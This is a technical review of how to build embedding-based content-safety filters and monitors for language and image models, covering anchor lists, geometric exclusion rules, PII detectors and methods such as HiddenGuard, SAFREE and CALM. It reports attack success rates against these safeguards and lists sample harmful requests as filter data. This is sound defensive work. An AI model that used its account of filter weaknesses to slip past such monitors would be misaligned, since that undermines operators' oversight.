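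A builder can find candidate anchors in datasets where people have marked the offensive words. Li, Sheng and colleagues name two in *From Judgment to Interference*: a benchmark of posts from Twitter and Gab, and the data from a 2021 competition on finding toxic spans. The builder can then check how often annotators marked each word. A word marked in, say, 190 of its 200 appearances is a reasonable anchor, while one marked in 60 of 200 is usually harmless and has to be judged in context. Both datasets contain mostly short texts written by people, so the counts may not hold for a chatbot's long answers.

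A list of slurs can't catch hateful text that contains none of them. Li and colleagues tested several detectors on ToxiGen, which contains few explicit slurs. HateBERT, a model built to detect abusive language, detected 44% of the harmful texts. The team's own 7-billion-parameter monitor detected 69%, but 43% of the texts it flagged were harmless. A filter should therefore use a trained classifier alongside the slur anchors, though the classifier will also miss many harmful texts.

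### Words for violence

Violent words make poor anchors on their own because they also appear in harmless text, like "kill" in the question about a frozen process. *HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a "killer slideshow" that will knock the audience dead. Patients describe shooting pains, and historians write about massacres.

A better anchor names an act and a target, for example "threatening to injure a particular person" or "praising an attack on civilians". The builder can take such descriptions from the operator's content policy and add a few example sentences to each. The policy has to specify which violent text it forbids, because a threat, a news report and a scene in a crime novel may all describe the same act. If it forbids only threats and praise, the safe set needs to include news and fiction about violence.

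A description like this scores a whole passage and doesn't show which words to remove. HiddenGuard is an attempt to find those words with two trained networks in place of anchors:

1. The first network, the activator, reads a hidden state at layer 30 of the language model and gives the text so far a score s.
2. If s exceeds a threshold τ, the system enters redaction mode.
3. The second network, the router, then gives each new token j its own harm score r_j, based on hidden states.
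4. If r_j exceeds a second threshold ξ, the user sees a redaction mark instead of the token. The model itself continues from the original token, so the rest of the sentence still fits together.

So the system hides a token only if s > τ and r_j > ξ. A violent word in a harmless text should survive because the activator never switches on redaction mode. The paper is less clear about how much context the router gets. The router's formula includes tokens on both sides of the current one, but later tokens don't exist yet during generation, and the step-by-step procedure passes only the current token.

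The team trained the two networks on harmful texts in which GPT-4o had marked the harmful segments. The team then refined the marks character by character and converted them to token labels. The collection has 4,993 entries, including 999 for testing, and the team added a similar number of harmless training texts.

The activator classified at least 99.97% of texts correctly on all three models tested, perhaps partly because the harmful texts were so different from the harmless chats. The router's F1 was between 0.85 and 0.88 when a harmful passage counted as redacted only if every token was removed, and between 0.90 and 0.96 when removing 90% of the tokens was enough. The claim of more than 90%, which Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeat in the abstract of the conference version, therefore fits only the looser standard. Under that standard, the remaining tokens may be as minor as one digit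 of a phone number or may include the one ingredient that matters. The stricter F1 for Mistral 7B also looks wrong, because the reported precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.87 imply about 0.90, not the reported 0.85.

HiddenGuard also offers some evidence on single-token anchors. Harmless and harmful tokens overlapped substantially on a two-dimensional map of the activator's token representations. Reducing the representations to two dimensions can hide a real gap, but the overlap is consistent with the problem with "killer". Removing the activator lowered F1 from 0.86 to 0.65, and removing the router lowered it to 0.77. An anchor-set filter could divide the work in the same way, checking its word anchors only after a passage-level anchor flags the text.

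The slideshow request only illustrates the aim, and the paper reports no separate test on figurative language. The team put XSTest's dangerous-sounding questions into the training data, so they were no longer an independent test. A builder who wants to know whether the filter allows "killer slideshow" will have to write figurative test sentences.

### Personal data

The distance between two vectors cannot capture whether sharing a phone number is harmless or a leak, because that depends on who sends the text and who receives it. For example, most embeddings will put "The pharmacy's number is 555-0142" close to "My sister's number is 555-0143", although only the second number is private. The sister can harmlessly give her number to her doctor, but it is a leak if the doctor's chatbot gives it to a stranger.

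Identifiers such as phone numbers are bad anchors because the position of one number in embedding space is almost no help in working out who owns another. Using a real phone number as an anchor would also add personal data to the filter's own files. Filters for personal data rely mostly on pattern matching and named-entity recognition instead. Pattern matching looks for a fixed format, such as three digits, a hyphen and four digits. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to mark the names of people, organizations and places.

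Neither patterns nor named-entity recognition is good enough alone. *PIIBench* (2026) merges ten public datasets and tests existing detectors on them. The best detector, Microsoft's open-source Presidio, combines both methods but reached an F1 of only 0.14. Its patterns found email addresses, phone numbers and dates that the other entity-recognition models missed entirely. One of those models was right 70% of the time when it marked something, but it found only 2% of the personal data in the datasets.

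Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, compared Presidio with newer detectors and found it the weakest. Their benchmark consists of machine-generated records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data in three levels of sensitivity. The highest level covers health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, among others. These are the results on a sample of 1,000 records:

| Detector | Method | F1, all types | Share found, most sensitive types |
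|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and entity recognition | 0.20 | 7% |
| GLiNER | Entity recognition with categories chosen by the user | 0.32 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained token classifier | 0.51 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model with instructions | 0.60 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model with instructions | 0.64 | 77% |

Presidio's 7% is unsurprising, since a person's religion has no format for a pattern to match. The tool also found only 2% of partial identifiers, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, while the two language models found 78% and 84%. The Privacy Filter's 57% slightly overstates its ability, because much of the score came from broad labels for account and identity numbers, and it still had difficulty detecting religion. All these figures come from synthetic text, so they are better evidence of how the tools rank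 than of how well they would perform on real messages.

Combining methods can improve the detection of personal data. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) reports that its hybrid system found 60.5% of personal data, compared with 43.7% for GPT-4o with a plain instruction and 36.2% for named-entity recognition. The study acknowledges that the comparison with named-entity recognition is uneven, because those models covered only a few general categories.

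Scores like these also depend on what each dataset's makers chose to call personal data. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, point out that labels differ on whether a business phone number or the last four digits of a credit card count. One benchmark counts an identifier only if it belongs to the person who wrote the text. To get consistent labels, they defined 12 types of identifier, specifying for each what belongs in the category, what evidence a label needs, which characters to mark and how to treat common edge cases. They then used a language model to apply the definitions to 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets.

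On AI4Privacy, a widely used benchmark, this removed between 59% and 86% of the labels in five categories, including passport and credit card numbers. Many of the original labels marked arbitrary strings in sentences that gave no hint of what the strings were. Words that name the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54% of the texts that kept their label and in 0.24% of those that lost it. This gap is partly a result of the definitions, which require supporting context for ambiguous strings. Two other language models judged a sample of the removals and agreed with 68% and 72% of them, so a fair number remain debatable.

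Hsu and Berlin then trained a small detector on the new labels and compared it with three larger ones at a low false-alarm rate, which they set using 100,000 real chatbot conversations. The small detector found the largest share of identifiers in 11 of 14 comparisons under their own labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones. Like HiddenGuard, it makes one decision about the whole text and another about each token, and it keeps a marked passage only if both agree on the category. It marks every identifier it recognizes and leaves the application to decide which ones are private.

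This leaves two uses for anchors. The first is to check the words around a pattern match, so that "passport", "travel document" and their translations all count as evidence that a nine-character string is a passport number. Existing rule-based systems do this with fixed word lists, and measuring nearness to an anchor would also cover wording missing from those lists. Anchors can also describe sensitive subjects that have no format, such as "a named person's illness" or "a named person's criminal record". The published lists of types, such as the 12 from Cisco or the 51 in REDACT, are a good starting point for both uses. None of these four studies tested anchors for either use.

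Texts that mention personal data without revealing any should go in the safe set. Vats and colleagues label such cases separately, for example a sentence about what would happen if an employee earned a certain number of sick days. A privacy policy or a form with empty fields would also be close to descriptions of personal data in embedding space, even though it discloses none.

### Illegal instructions

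Instructions for a crime use the vocabulary of recipes, repair manuals and office work. Intent often separates the legal version from the illegal one, as when a locksmith and a burglar ask the same question about a lock. Laws also differ by place, so the same question about growing cannabis at home can concern a legal activity in one place and a crime in another.

Single words reveal little here, as Li and colleagues' FineHarm dataset shows. It contains about 29,000 pairs of prompts and chatbot responses, and roughly 12,800 of the responses are harmful. A language model split each response into sentences and labelled each one harmful or harmless. The team kept only responses whose sentence labels were consistent with the label for the whole response. They then marked every content word, such as a noun, verb or adjective, in the harmful sentences as harmful. If "Heat the mixture in a clean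 pan" came from a drug recipe, this rule would mark "heat", "mixture", "clean" and "pan". A filter builder who used the most frequently marked words as anchors would exclude most text about cooking.

The team chose this rule after trying three others. For each of the four, they trained a monitor on the resulting labels and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. The content-word rule gave 97.9%, and marking every word in a harmful response gave 95.4%. Asking GPT-4o-mini which words to delete to make the text harmless gave 92.8%. The worst rule, at 89.9%, marked words whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored one. *Beyond Token Positions* used a similar comparison to find refusal words, so a method that works for the safe set may work badly for the excluded set. These scores measure how well the monitor classified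 whole responses, so they don't establish that the marked words were the harmful ones.

The finished monitor reads the response as the model writes it and scores each token based on the prompt and the preceding text. It stops the response once a set number of tokens, four in the main test, have scored above a threshold. Requiring more tokens reduces false alarms but misses more harm. As the number rose from one to ten, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Three sizes of monitor reached a macro F1 of 95.6% to 97.9% after reading 18% of the response on average. Context evidently helps the monitor detect harm that single words don't reveal. One response condemned poaching, then continued with "However" and a guide. The monitor responded to the "However", a word that no sensible anchor list would contain.

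The monitor did much worse on data from a different source. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its macro F1 was between 66% and 70%. The largest version found 43% of the harmful cases, and 54% of its alarms were false. Good results on test examples from the same source as the training data are therefore weak evidence of how well a filter will perform in use, and this applies to anchor-based filters too.

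For illegal instructions, whole examples are the most promising anchors. *Safety Anchor* reports a small test that used one question about bomb-making as the only anchor and measured squared distances between final hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. The average squared distance from the anchor was 2.5 for 100 other harmful requests and 6.8 for 100 harmless texts. But the harmless texts were sentences from film reviews, which differ from a bomb question in nearly every way. The test doesn't show where a harder case, such as a question about the history of explosives, would fall.

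Public benchmarks such as HarmBench and BeaverTails supply example requests, and the operator's own logs contain requests from its actual users. A builder should group the examples by subject, because the average embedding of requests about drug-making, fraud and hacking may lie close to none of them. Each group needs harmless examples on the same subject in the safe set, or the filter will mostly measure the topic. Anchors can't settle questions of intent or jurisdiction, so doubtful cases need a classifier that reads the whole conversation and a policy on which country's law applies.

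### An audit of 24 published anchors

The appendix of *Safety Anchor* lists all 24 prompts from which the researchers drew their anchors. The first 16 are short commands, nearly all for something plainly dangerous or criminal, including weapons, drugs, poison, theft and assassination. The last eight sound like questions from real users, and most are less clearly harmful. The table gives a harmless reading of each and a possible decision for a builder reusing the list as excluded anchors.

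| Request | Harmless reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| How to put a horse out of its misery | An owner with a dying animal | Move to the safe set |
| How to get a wife's password in secret | Hardly any | Keep |
| How to hunt humans | A game or a film plot | Rewrite so that the victims are clearly real |
| Insults for people from one country | Research for a novel | Rewrite without the country |
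| How to join a gang | A teenager under pressure, or a student of crime | Remove |
| Why the chatbot dislikes black people | A complaint about bias | Move to the safe set |
| How to find the limit on a mother's credit card in order to shop | A child who has permission | Remove |
| How to learn hacking to earn money at home | Paid security testing | Move to the safe set |

Using the horse question as an excluded anchor would do the most obvious damage, because it would also exclude questions about putting down a sick pet. People ask those in distress, and the simple answer is to call a vet. The credit card question is more suspicious, since the writer has "found" the card, but the harm depends on whether the mother agreed. Its closest neighbours are probably ordinary banking questions about credit limits. The request for insults is worth excluding, but if the anchor names a country, the excluded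 region may shift towards any text about that country.

Some of the first 16 need care too. The request about evading tax through offshore accounts is close to questions about legal tax planning. The request about suicide belongs on the list only if the filter can respond with crisis support, because a bare refusal could leave someone in danger.

The list also contains no slurs, and it has requests about passwords and cards but no actual personal data. Every entry is an English prompt, so the list is better suited to filtering English requests than to filtering answers. The paper gives no reason for including any individual entry, so a later reviewer would have to guess why, for example, the horse is included.

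These flaws would matter in a distance filter, though they matter little in fine-tuning, where randomly selected anchors worked well. A random draw of eight anchors, the number used in the main experiments, has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the five prompts that are moved or removed in the table.

### Writing, reviewing and documenting a list

The definitions that Hsu and Berlin wrote for personal data are a useful model for the other categories as well. A procedure based on them and on the problems above could run as follows:

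1. **Define each category before collecting anchors.** Write down what belongs, what evidence is necessary and how to treat quotation, fiction, news and hypothetical cases. Name the country whose law applies.
2. **Take out what another tool does better.** Exact slurs go to a blocklist and fixed formats go to pattern matching.
3. **Collect candidates in the form that the filter will see.** Use requests to check prompts and answers to check responses. Invent all personal data.
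4. **Write a harmless near-miss for every candidate.** For a request to get into someone else's account, this might be a question about recovering one's own. If the two differ only in who is asking, drop the candidate. Put some near-misses in the safe set and keep the rest for testing.
5. **Have at least two people judge each candidate separately.** Include someone who knows the language and the community concerned. Rewrite or drop whatever they disagree on.
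6. **Embed the survivors and read their nearest neighbours in a large sample of ordinary text.** An anchor whose neighbours are mostly harmless needs rewriting, however dangerous it sounds.
7. **Run the filter on new text, read a sample of its decisions and correct the definitions.** Hsu and Berlin did this repeatedly while developing theirs.

High raw agreement in step 5 can be mostly due to chance. Two people who checked the sensitivity levels in REDACT agreed on 90.5% of the items, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement. Reviewers of an anchor list will face the same problem if nearly every candidate is obviously harmful, so the batch should include plenty of near-misses.

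Each anchor then needs a record that lets a stranger understand and challenge it. An invented example might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Anchor | "Find out where this woman lives without her knowing" |
| Category and form | Personal data; example request |
| Source | Written for this list |
| Language and jurisdiction | English; all countries served |
| Reason | Asks for a private person's address without consent |
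| Harmless near-miss | "Find the address of the tax office" |
| Reviewers | Two in favour, none against |
| Representation | Name and version of the encoder, and the layer if there is one |
| Next review | In six months, or when the encoder changes |

The entry for the representation matters because a new encoder can give the same sentence different neighbours. After changing the encoder, the builder should repeat step 6 for every anchor, even those nobody has questioned.

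## Turning anchors into an excluded region

The two finished anchor lists are only scattered points in embedding space, and most of the text a filter processes will fall between or beyond them. The builder therefore needs a rule for which parts of the space to exclude. Five simple rules can do this, but even with the same anchors, one rule can block a sentence that another allows.

An invented two-dimensional example shows the disagreement. The anchors and a new text q are all vectors of length 1, so each is a point on the unit circle, described by a single angle. The safe anchors lie at 0°, 20° and −30°, and the excluded anchors at 90° and 120°. The new text starts at 20°, on top of a safe anchor, and its angle increases until a rule excludes it. In the formulas, s is a safe anchor, e is an excluded anchor, and the dot product q · e equals cosine similarity because the vectors have length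 1.

### A ball or cone around each excluded anchor

*Exclude q if q · e ≥ c for at least one excluded anchor e.*

This rule excludes anything that closely resembles a known bad example. For vectors of length 1, a cone and a ball can define the same excluded region, because ‖q − e‖² = 2 − 2(q · e). A cosine of at least 0.9 therefore means a distance of at most √0.2, or about 0.45.

The angle with a cosine of 0.9 is 25.8°. The cone around the 90° anchor starts at 90 − 25.8 = 64.2°, and the cone around the 120° anchor ends at 145.8°. The two overlap, so the rule excludes everything from 64.2° to 145.8°.

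This method does not use safe anchors. The builder can explain any block by looking up the anchor that caused it, and can set a different value of c for each anchor. However, harmful text passes the filter if nobody collected an example like it.

### The nearest anchor

*Exclude q if its highest cosine with any excluded anchor is greater than its highest cosine with any safe anchor.*

On the way up from 20°, the closest safe anchor is at 20° and the closest excluded anchor is at 90°, so the boundary is halfway between them, at (20 + 90)/2 = 55°.

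This rule needs no threshold, but it assigns every text to one side, even text that resembles nothing on either list. At 180°, q has a cosine of 0.5 with the excluded anchor at 120° and −0.87 with the closest safe anchor, so the rule excludes it, whereas the cones would allow it. A message in a language that neither list covers could likewise be blocked or allowed only because one list is slightly closer.

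### A half-space between the centroids

*Exclude q if it is closer to the excluded centroid E than to the safe centroid S, which means (E − S) · q > (‖E‖² − ‖S‖²)/2.*

The boundary is a straight line in the plane and a flat surface in more dimensions. It crosses the line joining the two centroids at a right angle, halfway along. In the example:

1. The safe anchors are (1, 0), (0.940, 0.342) and (0.866, −0.5), so S = (0.935, −0.053).
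2. The excluded anchors are (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.866), so E = (−0.250, 0.933).
3. E − S = (−1.185, 0.986), and the right-hand side is (0.933 − 0.877)/2 = 0.028.
4. A text at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ), so the boundary is where −1.185 cos θ + 0.986 sin θ = 0.028. That gives θ = 51.3°.

The toy filter in the opening section instead compared cosines with the centroids, which is equivalent to scaling both centroids to length 1 first. With a cut-off of zero, this method would put the boundary at 50.9°.

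The rules now give different results for a text at 53°. The half-space rule blocks it because it is closer to the excluded centroid (a distance of 0.86) than to the safe one (0.91). The nearest-anchor rule allows it because the closest safe anchor is 33° away and the closest excluded anchor is 37° away. The cones also allow it because its highest cosine with an excluded anchor is cos 37° = 0.80, which is below 0.9.

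The half-space is the strictest of these rules here because of the safe anchor at −30°. That anchor is far from a text at 53°, but it lowers the safe centroid to about −3°, which shifts the boundary in the same direction. A varied safe set can therefore make a centroid filter stricter on text that resembles one of the safe anchors.

Suppose the builder notices the blocked text and adds a fourth safe anchor at 40°. The safe centroid moves to (0.893, 0.121), the right-hand side of the inequality rises to 0.060, and the half-space boundary moves to 57.1°. The nearest-anchor boundary moves to (40 + 90)/2 = 65°, and the cones do not change.

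| Rule | Exclusion starts, three safe anchors | Exclusion starts, four safe anchors | Text at 53° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 51.3° | 57.1° | Blocked, then allowed |
| Nearest anchor | 55° | 65° | Allowed both times |
| Cone, cosine 0.9 | 64.2° | 64.2° | Allowed both times |

One new anchor moved the nearest-anchor boundary by 10° and the half-space boundary by 6°. If the set had 300 safe anchors, the new one would hardly move the centroid, but it could still shift the nearest-anchor boundary by the full 10°. This makes individual mistakes easier to correct in a nearest-anchor filter, but it also means that one badly chosen anchor can do more damage.

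### A soft potential over nearby anchors

A compromise is to let several nearby anchors vote, with closer ones counting for more. For a set of anchors A:

U(q; A) = −t log( (1/k) Σ exp((q · a − 1)/t) )

The sum runs over the k anchors in A closest to q. U is zero if q coincides with all of them and grows as q moves away, so it behaves like a distance. The rule excludes q if its potential is lower for the excluded set than for the safe set. The filter in *HoloAegis* uses this rule with k = 10 and t = 0.05.

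The setting t controls how fast an anchor's weight falls with distance. With k = 2 and t = 0.05, the boundary in the three-anchor example is at 55.0°, the same as under the nearest-anchor rule, because the second-closest safe anchor has less than 1% of the weight of the closest. At t = 1 the boundary is at 57.6°. As t grows without limit, the rule becomes a comparison of average cosines, and the boundary approaches 58.0°. If k also includes every anchor, a very large t makes the excluded region a half-space through the origin, with its boundary at about 50°.

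Dividing by k makes U lower when q is close to many anchors than when it is equally close to only one. With k = 10 and t = 0.05, if q is close to one anchor a and far from the other nine, U is roughly the distance term 1 − q · a plus t log k, where t log k is 0.115. If q is equally close to all ten, U is just the distance term. One badly chosen anchor therefore does less damage than it would under the nearest-anchor rule.

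### The subspace that the excluded anchors span

*Exclude q if ‖Pq‖ ≥ c, where P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ and the columns of C are the excluded anchors.*

The projection Pq is the closest point to q that can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the excluded anchors. Its length measures how much of q can be built this way. The formula requires that no anchor can be built from the others in the same way.

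The rule fails in the example because two anchors in different directions span the whole plane, so ‖Pq‖ is 1 for every text, including the safe anchors.

Even with the 90° anchor alone, the score can't distinguish texts that point toward the anchor from texts that point away from it. The subspace is now the vertical line, so ‖Pq‖ = |sin θ|. Texts at 53° and −53° both score 0.80, although their cosines with the anchor are 0.80 and −0.80. Their scores match because the subspace includes negative multiples of the anchor as well as positive ones. The safe anchor at −30° scores 0.50 and the one at 20° scores 0.34, so the one further from the excluded anchor counts as more suspicious.

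If an axis runs from threatening to reassuring text, a filter based on projection length treats both ends alike. A detector should therefore keep the sign by using the plain dot product or a half-space. Subspaces are better suited to removal, since q − Pq has no component along any excluded anchor.

### What changes in hundreds of dimensions

Each cone in the example has a cut-off of 0.9 and covers 14% of the circle. In 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, a cone with the same cut-off covers almost none of the sphere. Cosines between random directions cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so a cosine of 0.9 is about 25 standard deviations above the mean.

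Real embeddings are not random, though, and often cluster in one part of the space. Suppose that 80% of every vector's squared length lies along one shared direction. Two unrelated texts then have a cosine of about 0.80, and a cut-off of 0.9 requires a cosine of only 0.5 between the rest of the two vectors. Subtracting the average embedding of a large sample of ordinary text, and then rescaling to length 1, removes most of this effect. Yang and colleagues did the subtraction for their refusal and harm words.

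Crowding also creates hubs, points that are close to nearly everything. In the same invented space, an anchor that lies exactly along the shared direction has a cosine of 0.89 with every text. Another anchor can be closer to a text only if their distinctive parts have a cosine of at least 0.47. A single vague excluded anchor could therefore be closest to a large share of harmless messages. To find hubs, the builder can run a sample of ordinary text through the filter, count how often each anchor is closest, and rewrite any that are closest far more often than the rest.

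Averaging also produces hubs, because it cancels out what the anchors don't share. In this space, an unrelated text has a cosine of 0.893 with the centroid of 100 unrelated anchors and 0.873 with the centroid of five. A filter with a long, varied safe list and a short excluded list would therefore start with a small bias towards letting text through.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed mathematically that the cosine can be arbitrary in certain linear models. These models make predictions from dot products between two tables of vectors. Stretching one axis in the first table and shrinking it equally in the second changes the cosines but leaves every prediction the same. For example, tripling the first axis turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. In other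 linear models, the penalties used to stabilize training implicitly determine the cosines. The proofs don't cover deep networks, but Steck and colleagues warn against trusting the cosine blindly there too, because deep networks combine several such penalties.

Even within one model, a single threshold may not suit every word. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) fitted a regression to pairs of uses in which a word had the same meaning. The predicted cosine fell by 0.0096 each time the word's frequency doubled, so a word about a thousand times as common as another would score nearly 0.1 lower. The regression explained only 24% of the variation, so it can't support a correction formula, but the tendency is a reason to set c separately for common and rare anchors.

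Cosine also weights every dimension of a rescaled vector equally, though only some may hold useful information. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested this by fitting a weight to each dimension, using phrases that state physical measurements. Agreement with the correct ranking, where 100 is perfect, rose from 33.4 to 36.4 on average and from 35.7 to 48.1 for one encoder. Fitted weights may therefore make a weak filter usable with some encoders, but the average gain suggests that equal weighting is often not the main problem.

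Adding independent anchors makes the subspace they span capture more of a random vector. In d dimensions, a subspace spanned by k independent anchors captures on average k/d of a random vector's squared length. With 210 anchors and 768 dimensions, that is 27%, regardless of what the anchors mean.

### SAFREE and the removal of a subspace

The best-known use of an excluded subspace comes from image generation. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, edit the prompt of a text-to-image model before the model draws anything. The operator lists forbidden concepts in words, such as two or three phrases for nudity, and the method then works as follows:

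1. Embed each concept and use the embeddings as the columns of C.
2. For each token in the prompt, average the embeddings of all the other tokens and measure how much of that average lies outside the subspace, ‖(I − P)p‖, where I leaves a vector unchanged.
3. Flag the token if this distance is more than 1% above the average of the distances for the other tokens.
4. Remove the excluded component from each flagged token, then project the result onto the space spanned by the averages from step 2, so that it still fits the prompt.

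If leaving out a word moves the rest of the prompt away from the forbidden subspace, that word was pulling the prompt towards it.

Step 3 compares tokens only with one another, so it can flag harmless tokens and miss harmful ones. Suppose a harmless four-token prompt gives distances of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92. The cut-off for the last token is 0.909, so the method flags it, although the whole prompt is far from the subspace. If every token is equally harmful, all the distances are the same and the method flags nothing. Yoon and colleagues partly compensate by using the edited prompt for more or fewer drawing steps, depending on how much the projection changed it.

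On Stable Diffusion 1.4, five sets of prompts designed to produce nudity succeeded between 18% and 99% of the time without protection, and between 3% and 59% with SAFREE. On ordinary captions, a standard score for how well the image matches the text fell only slightly, from 31.3 to 31.1.

A further test suggests that choosing the right tokens mattered more than the projection. When the flagged tokens were blanked out instead of projected, 43% of one set of attacks and 51% of another succeeded. With projection alone, the rates were 42% and 60%. Projection was no better at stopping attacks overall, though it kept image quality slightly higher.

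SAFREE has worked less well on newer image models. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested it on five of them, using prompts that InGuard's own classifier had flagged. SAFREE turned between 21% and 58% of the unsafe images into safe ones, and it altered the content of 2.6% to 10% of the harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the hard cut-off in step 3, which leaves a token just below it unchanged but fully projects a token just above it. They instead blend the original and projected vectors, giving the projected one a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−δ/τ)), where δ is the token's distance from the cut-off and τ sets how gradual the change is. A token exactly at the cut-off gets half of each. They also build the subspace only from concepts in the risk categories that the classifier detected. The new version made 30% to 68% of the unsafe images safe and altered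 1.2% to 7.5% of the harmless ones. These results can't be attributed to the soft blend alone, because the new version also used cut-offs chosen for each model and category.

### Coverage against damage to harmless neighbours

An excluded region should cover harmful text that nobody listed and leave harmless text alone. Park, Lee and Shim (2026) argue in *Keep It CALM* that a single subspace for everything unsafe can't do both. They asked a language model for 30 terms in each of seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. They then embedded the terms in 768 dimensions with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

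Coverage was poor. Subspaces built from separate samples of ten terms from the same category had an overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical, so the region depended heavily on which words were sampled. Harmless categories did little better, at 0.62. (The paper also reports samples of 20, but two separate samples of that size would need 40 terms, and only 30 were available.) Different unsafe categories had an overlap of only 0.028, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories, 0.076 for groups of dog breeds, and about 0.01 expected for random subspaces. A subspace built from six categories also captured far less of the seventh than of the six.

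This is evidence that the encoder does not represent "unsafe" as a single direction or a few directions. Hate and self-harm have about as little in common geometrically as food and furniture.

A larger subspace would cover more of the anchors. To estimate how large it must be, Park and colleagues computed the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions needed to describe a set if every direction matters equally. It was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all 210 terms together. Any list of 210 varied words in 768 dimensions would probably need nearly as many directions, so the second figure may not be specific to these terms. Even so, a subspace large enough to cover the whole list would also catch much that isn't on it.

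Excluding an unsafe region damages nearby harmless terms more than distant ones. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones, such as "river" and "notebook". It caught 94.5% of unseen unsafe terms and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the general harmless ones, but it wrongly flagged 27% of allowed terms from combat sports, military history, action films, emergency medicine and butchery. Projecting out the pooled unsafe subspace also disturbed these nearby terms more than general harmless words, and the damage grew with the size of the subspace.

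However, the 27% depends on the training words and the lists, not just on geometry. The classifier learned from harmless words that were far from the boundary, so it had no examples showing that boxing and surgery are acceptable. Part of the conflict also comes from the lists. "Bleeding" is listed as unsafe under self-harm and as allowed under emergency medicine, and "skinning" is both shocking and an ordinary part of butchery. Identical words get identical embeddings here, so no boundary could classify both entries correctly.

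CALM replaces the global subspace with a half-space for each category. Each unsafe term has a harmless partner, such as "medicine" for "overdose" or "programming" for "hacking". For each category, the method subtracts each harmless term from its unsafe partner and averages the differences, which gives the vector from the harmless centroid to the unsafe one. It then rescales this vector to length 1. It edits a token only if the token's cosine with that direction is above −0.05, and moves it only as far as the boundary. For example, if a token of length 1 has a component of 0.30 in the unsafe direction, the edit reduces that component by 0.35.

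That cut-off is so low that it would catch many unrelated tokens, whose cosines lie near zero, so a routing step has to protect them. This step measures how much closer the whole prompt is to each unsafe term than to that term's partner. It combines these margins with a soft maximum of the same form as the potential above, and activates at most three categories for which the result is positive. The result can be positive even when the evidence is balanced. If half of the margins are 0.1 and the other half −0.1, the soft maximum with CALM's settings is 0.04 and the category switches on.

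When several categories are active, an allowed token must lie on the safe side of every boundary, inside a region called a polytope. Other methods use labelled examples to learn the faces of a polytope, or a barrier function that also defines the safe region.

On three sets of attack prompts for nudity, 8%, 18% and 18% of attacks succeeded against CALM, compared with 28%, 28% and 60% against SAFREE. The first SAFREE figure is more than double the 11% that Yoon and colleagues reported for the same benchmark, so the test setup clearly matters. CALM also corrects the image while the model is generating it, which a text filter can't do, so the more useful comparison leaves out that step. With the half-spaces alone, 10% of attacks succeeded, compared with 46% for projection onto a single pooled subspace. Each trial used only 30 prompts, but the gap is large.

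The pairing mattered more than the exact words in the lists. With only a quarter of the pairs, seven or eight per category, any change in the attack success rate was within noise. Lists written by two other language models also worked, though the attack success rate on one benchmark ranged from 1% to 8% depending on which model wrote them.

### What may carry over to text filters

Both SAFREE and CALM protect text-to-image systems, so their success rates don't indicate how well a chatbot filter would perform. Image prompts are short, and the harm is visible in the picture. Blood looks much the same whatever the reason for drawing it, so a list of forbidden things can block much of the harm. A text filter also has to handle requests whose harm depends on the asker's purpose, such as when a locksmith and a burglar ask the same question.

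*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) addresses that difficulty in language models and concludes that detectors reading a model's hidden states can detect risk but can't assess context. Splitting one region into seven doesn't solve this, because the harmful and harmless versions of a request may both fall in the same part of the same category.

The geometry is more likely to transfer. In any space, a vector and its negative have the same projection length, and adding an independent anchor enlarges the subspace the anchors span. Park and colleagues also found the same pattern in two other encoders, including T5, which was trained only on text. They did not test the hidden states of a text generator, and their terms were one to three words long, so full sentences might behave differently.

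A builder can find out with little effort by repeating Park and colleagues' test with the filter's own encoder. The test needs the two anchor lists, about 30 harmless near-misses per category from neither list, and a sample of ordinary text. The builder sets each rule's cut-off so that all five rules catch the same share of unseen harmful examples, then compares how many near-misses and ordinary texts each rule blocks. If a rule blocks few ordinary texts but a quarter of the near-misses, it has the problem that Park and colleagues describe, and the first fix to try is adding some of those near-misses to the safe set.

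## Learning the boundary from labelled examples

The rules so far need someone to pick the anchors and choose a shape to put around them. The main alternative is to fit the boundary to many texts labelled safe or unsafe. Ermellino and colleagues did this with only 500 prompts to detect harmful requests. SASA, Safety Polytope and BarrierSteer each fit a boundary and also use it to change what the model writes. All three work on a model's hidden states, so they suit only people who run the model themselves.

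### SASA: a learned direction that reweights the next token

Self-disciplined Autoregressive Sampling (SASA) resembles a filter with two centroids, but its "anchors" are about two million comments. In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) used comments that people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 1. They labelled comments rated exactly 0 as non-toxic (1.4 million) and the rest as toxic (0.6 million). They then ran each comment through the model they wanted to filter and kept the hidden state at the last token.

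Linear discriminant analysis, which Ermellino and colleagues used in their layer search, gives the direction w, and the boundary passes through the midpoint b between the two averages:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

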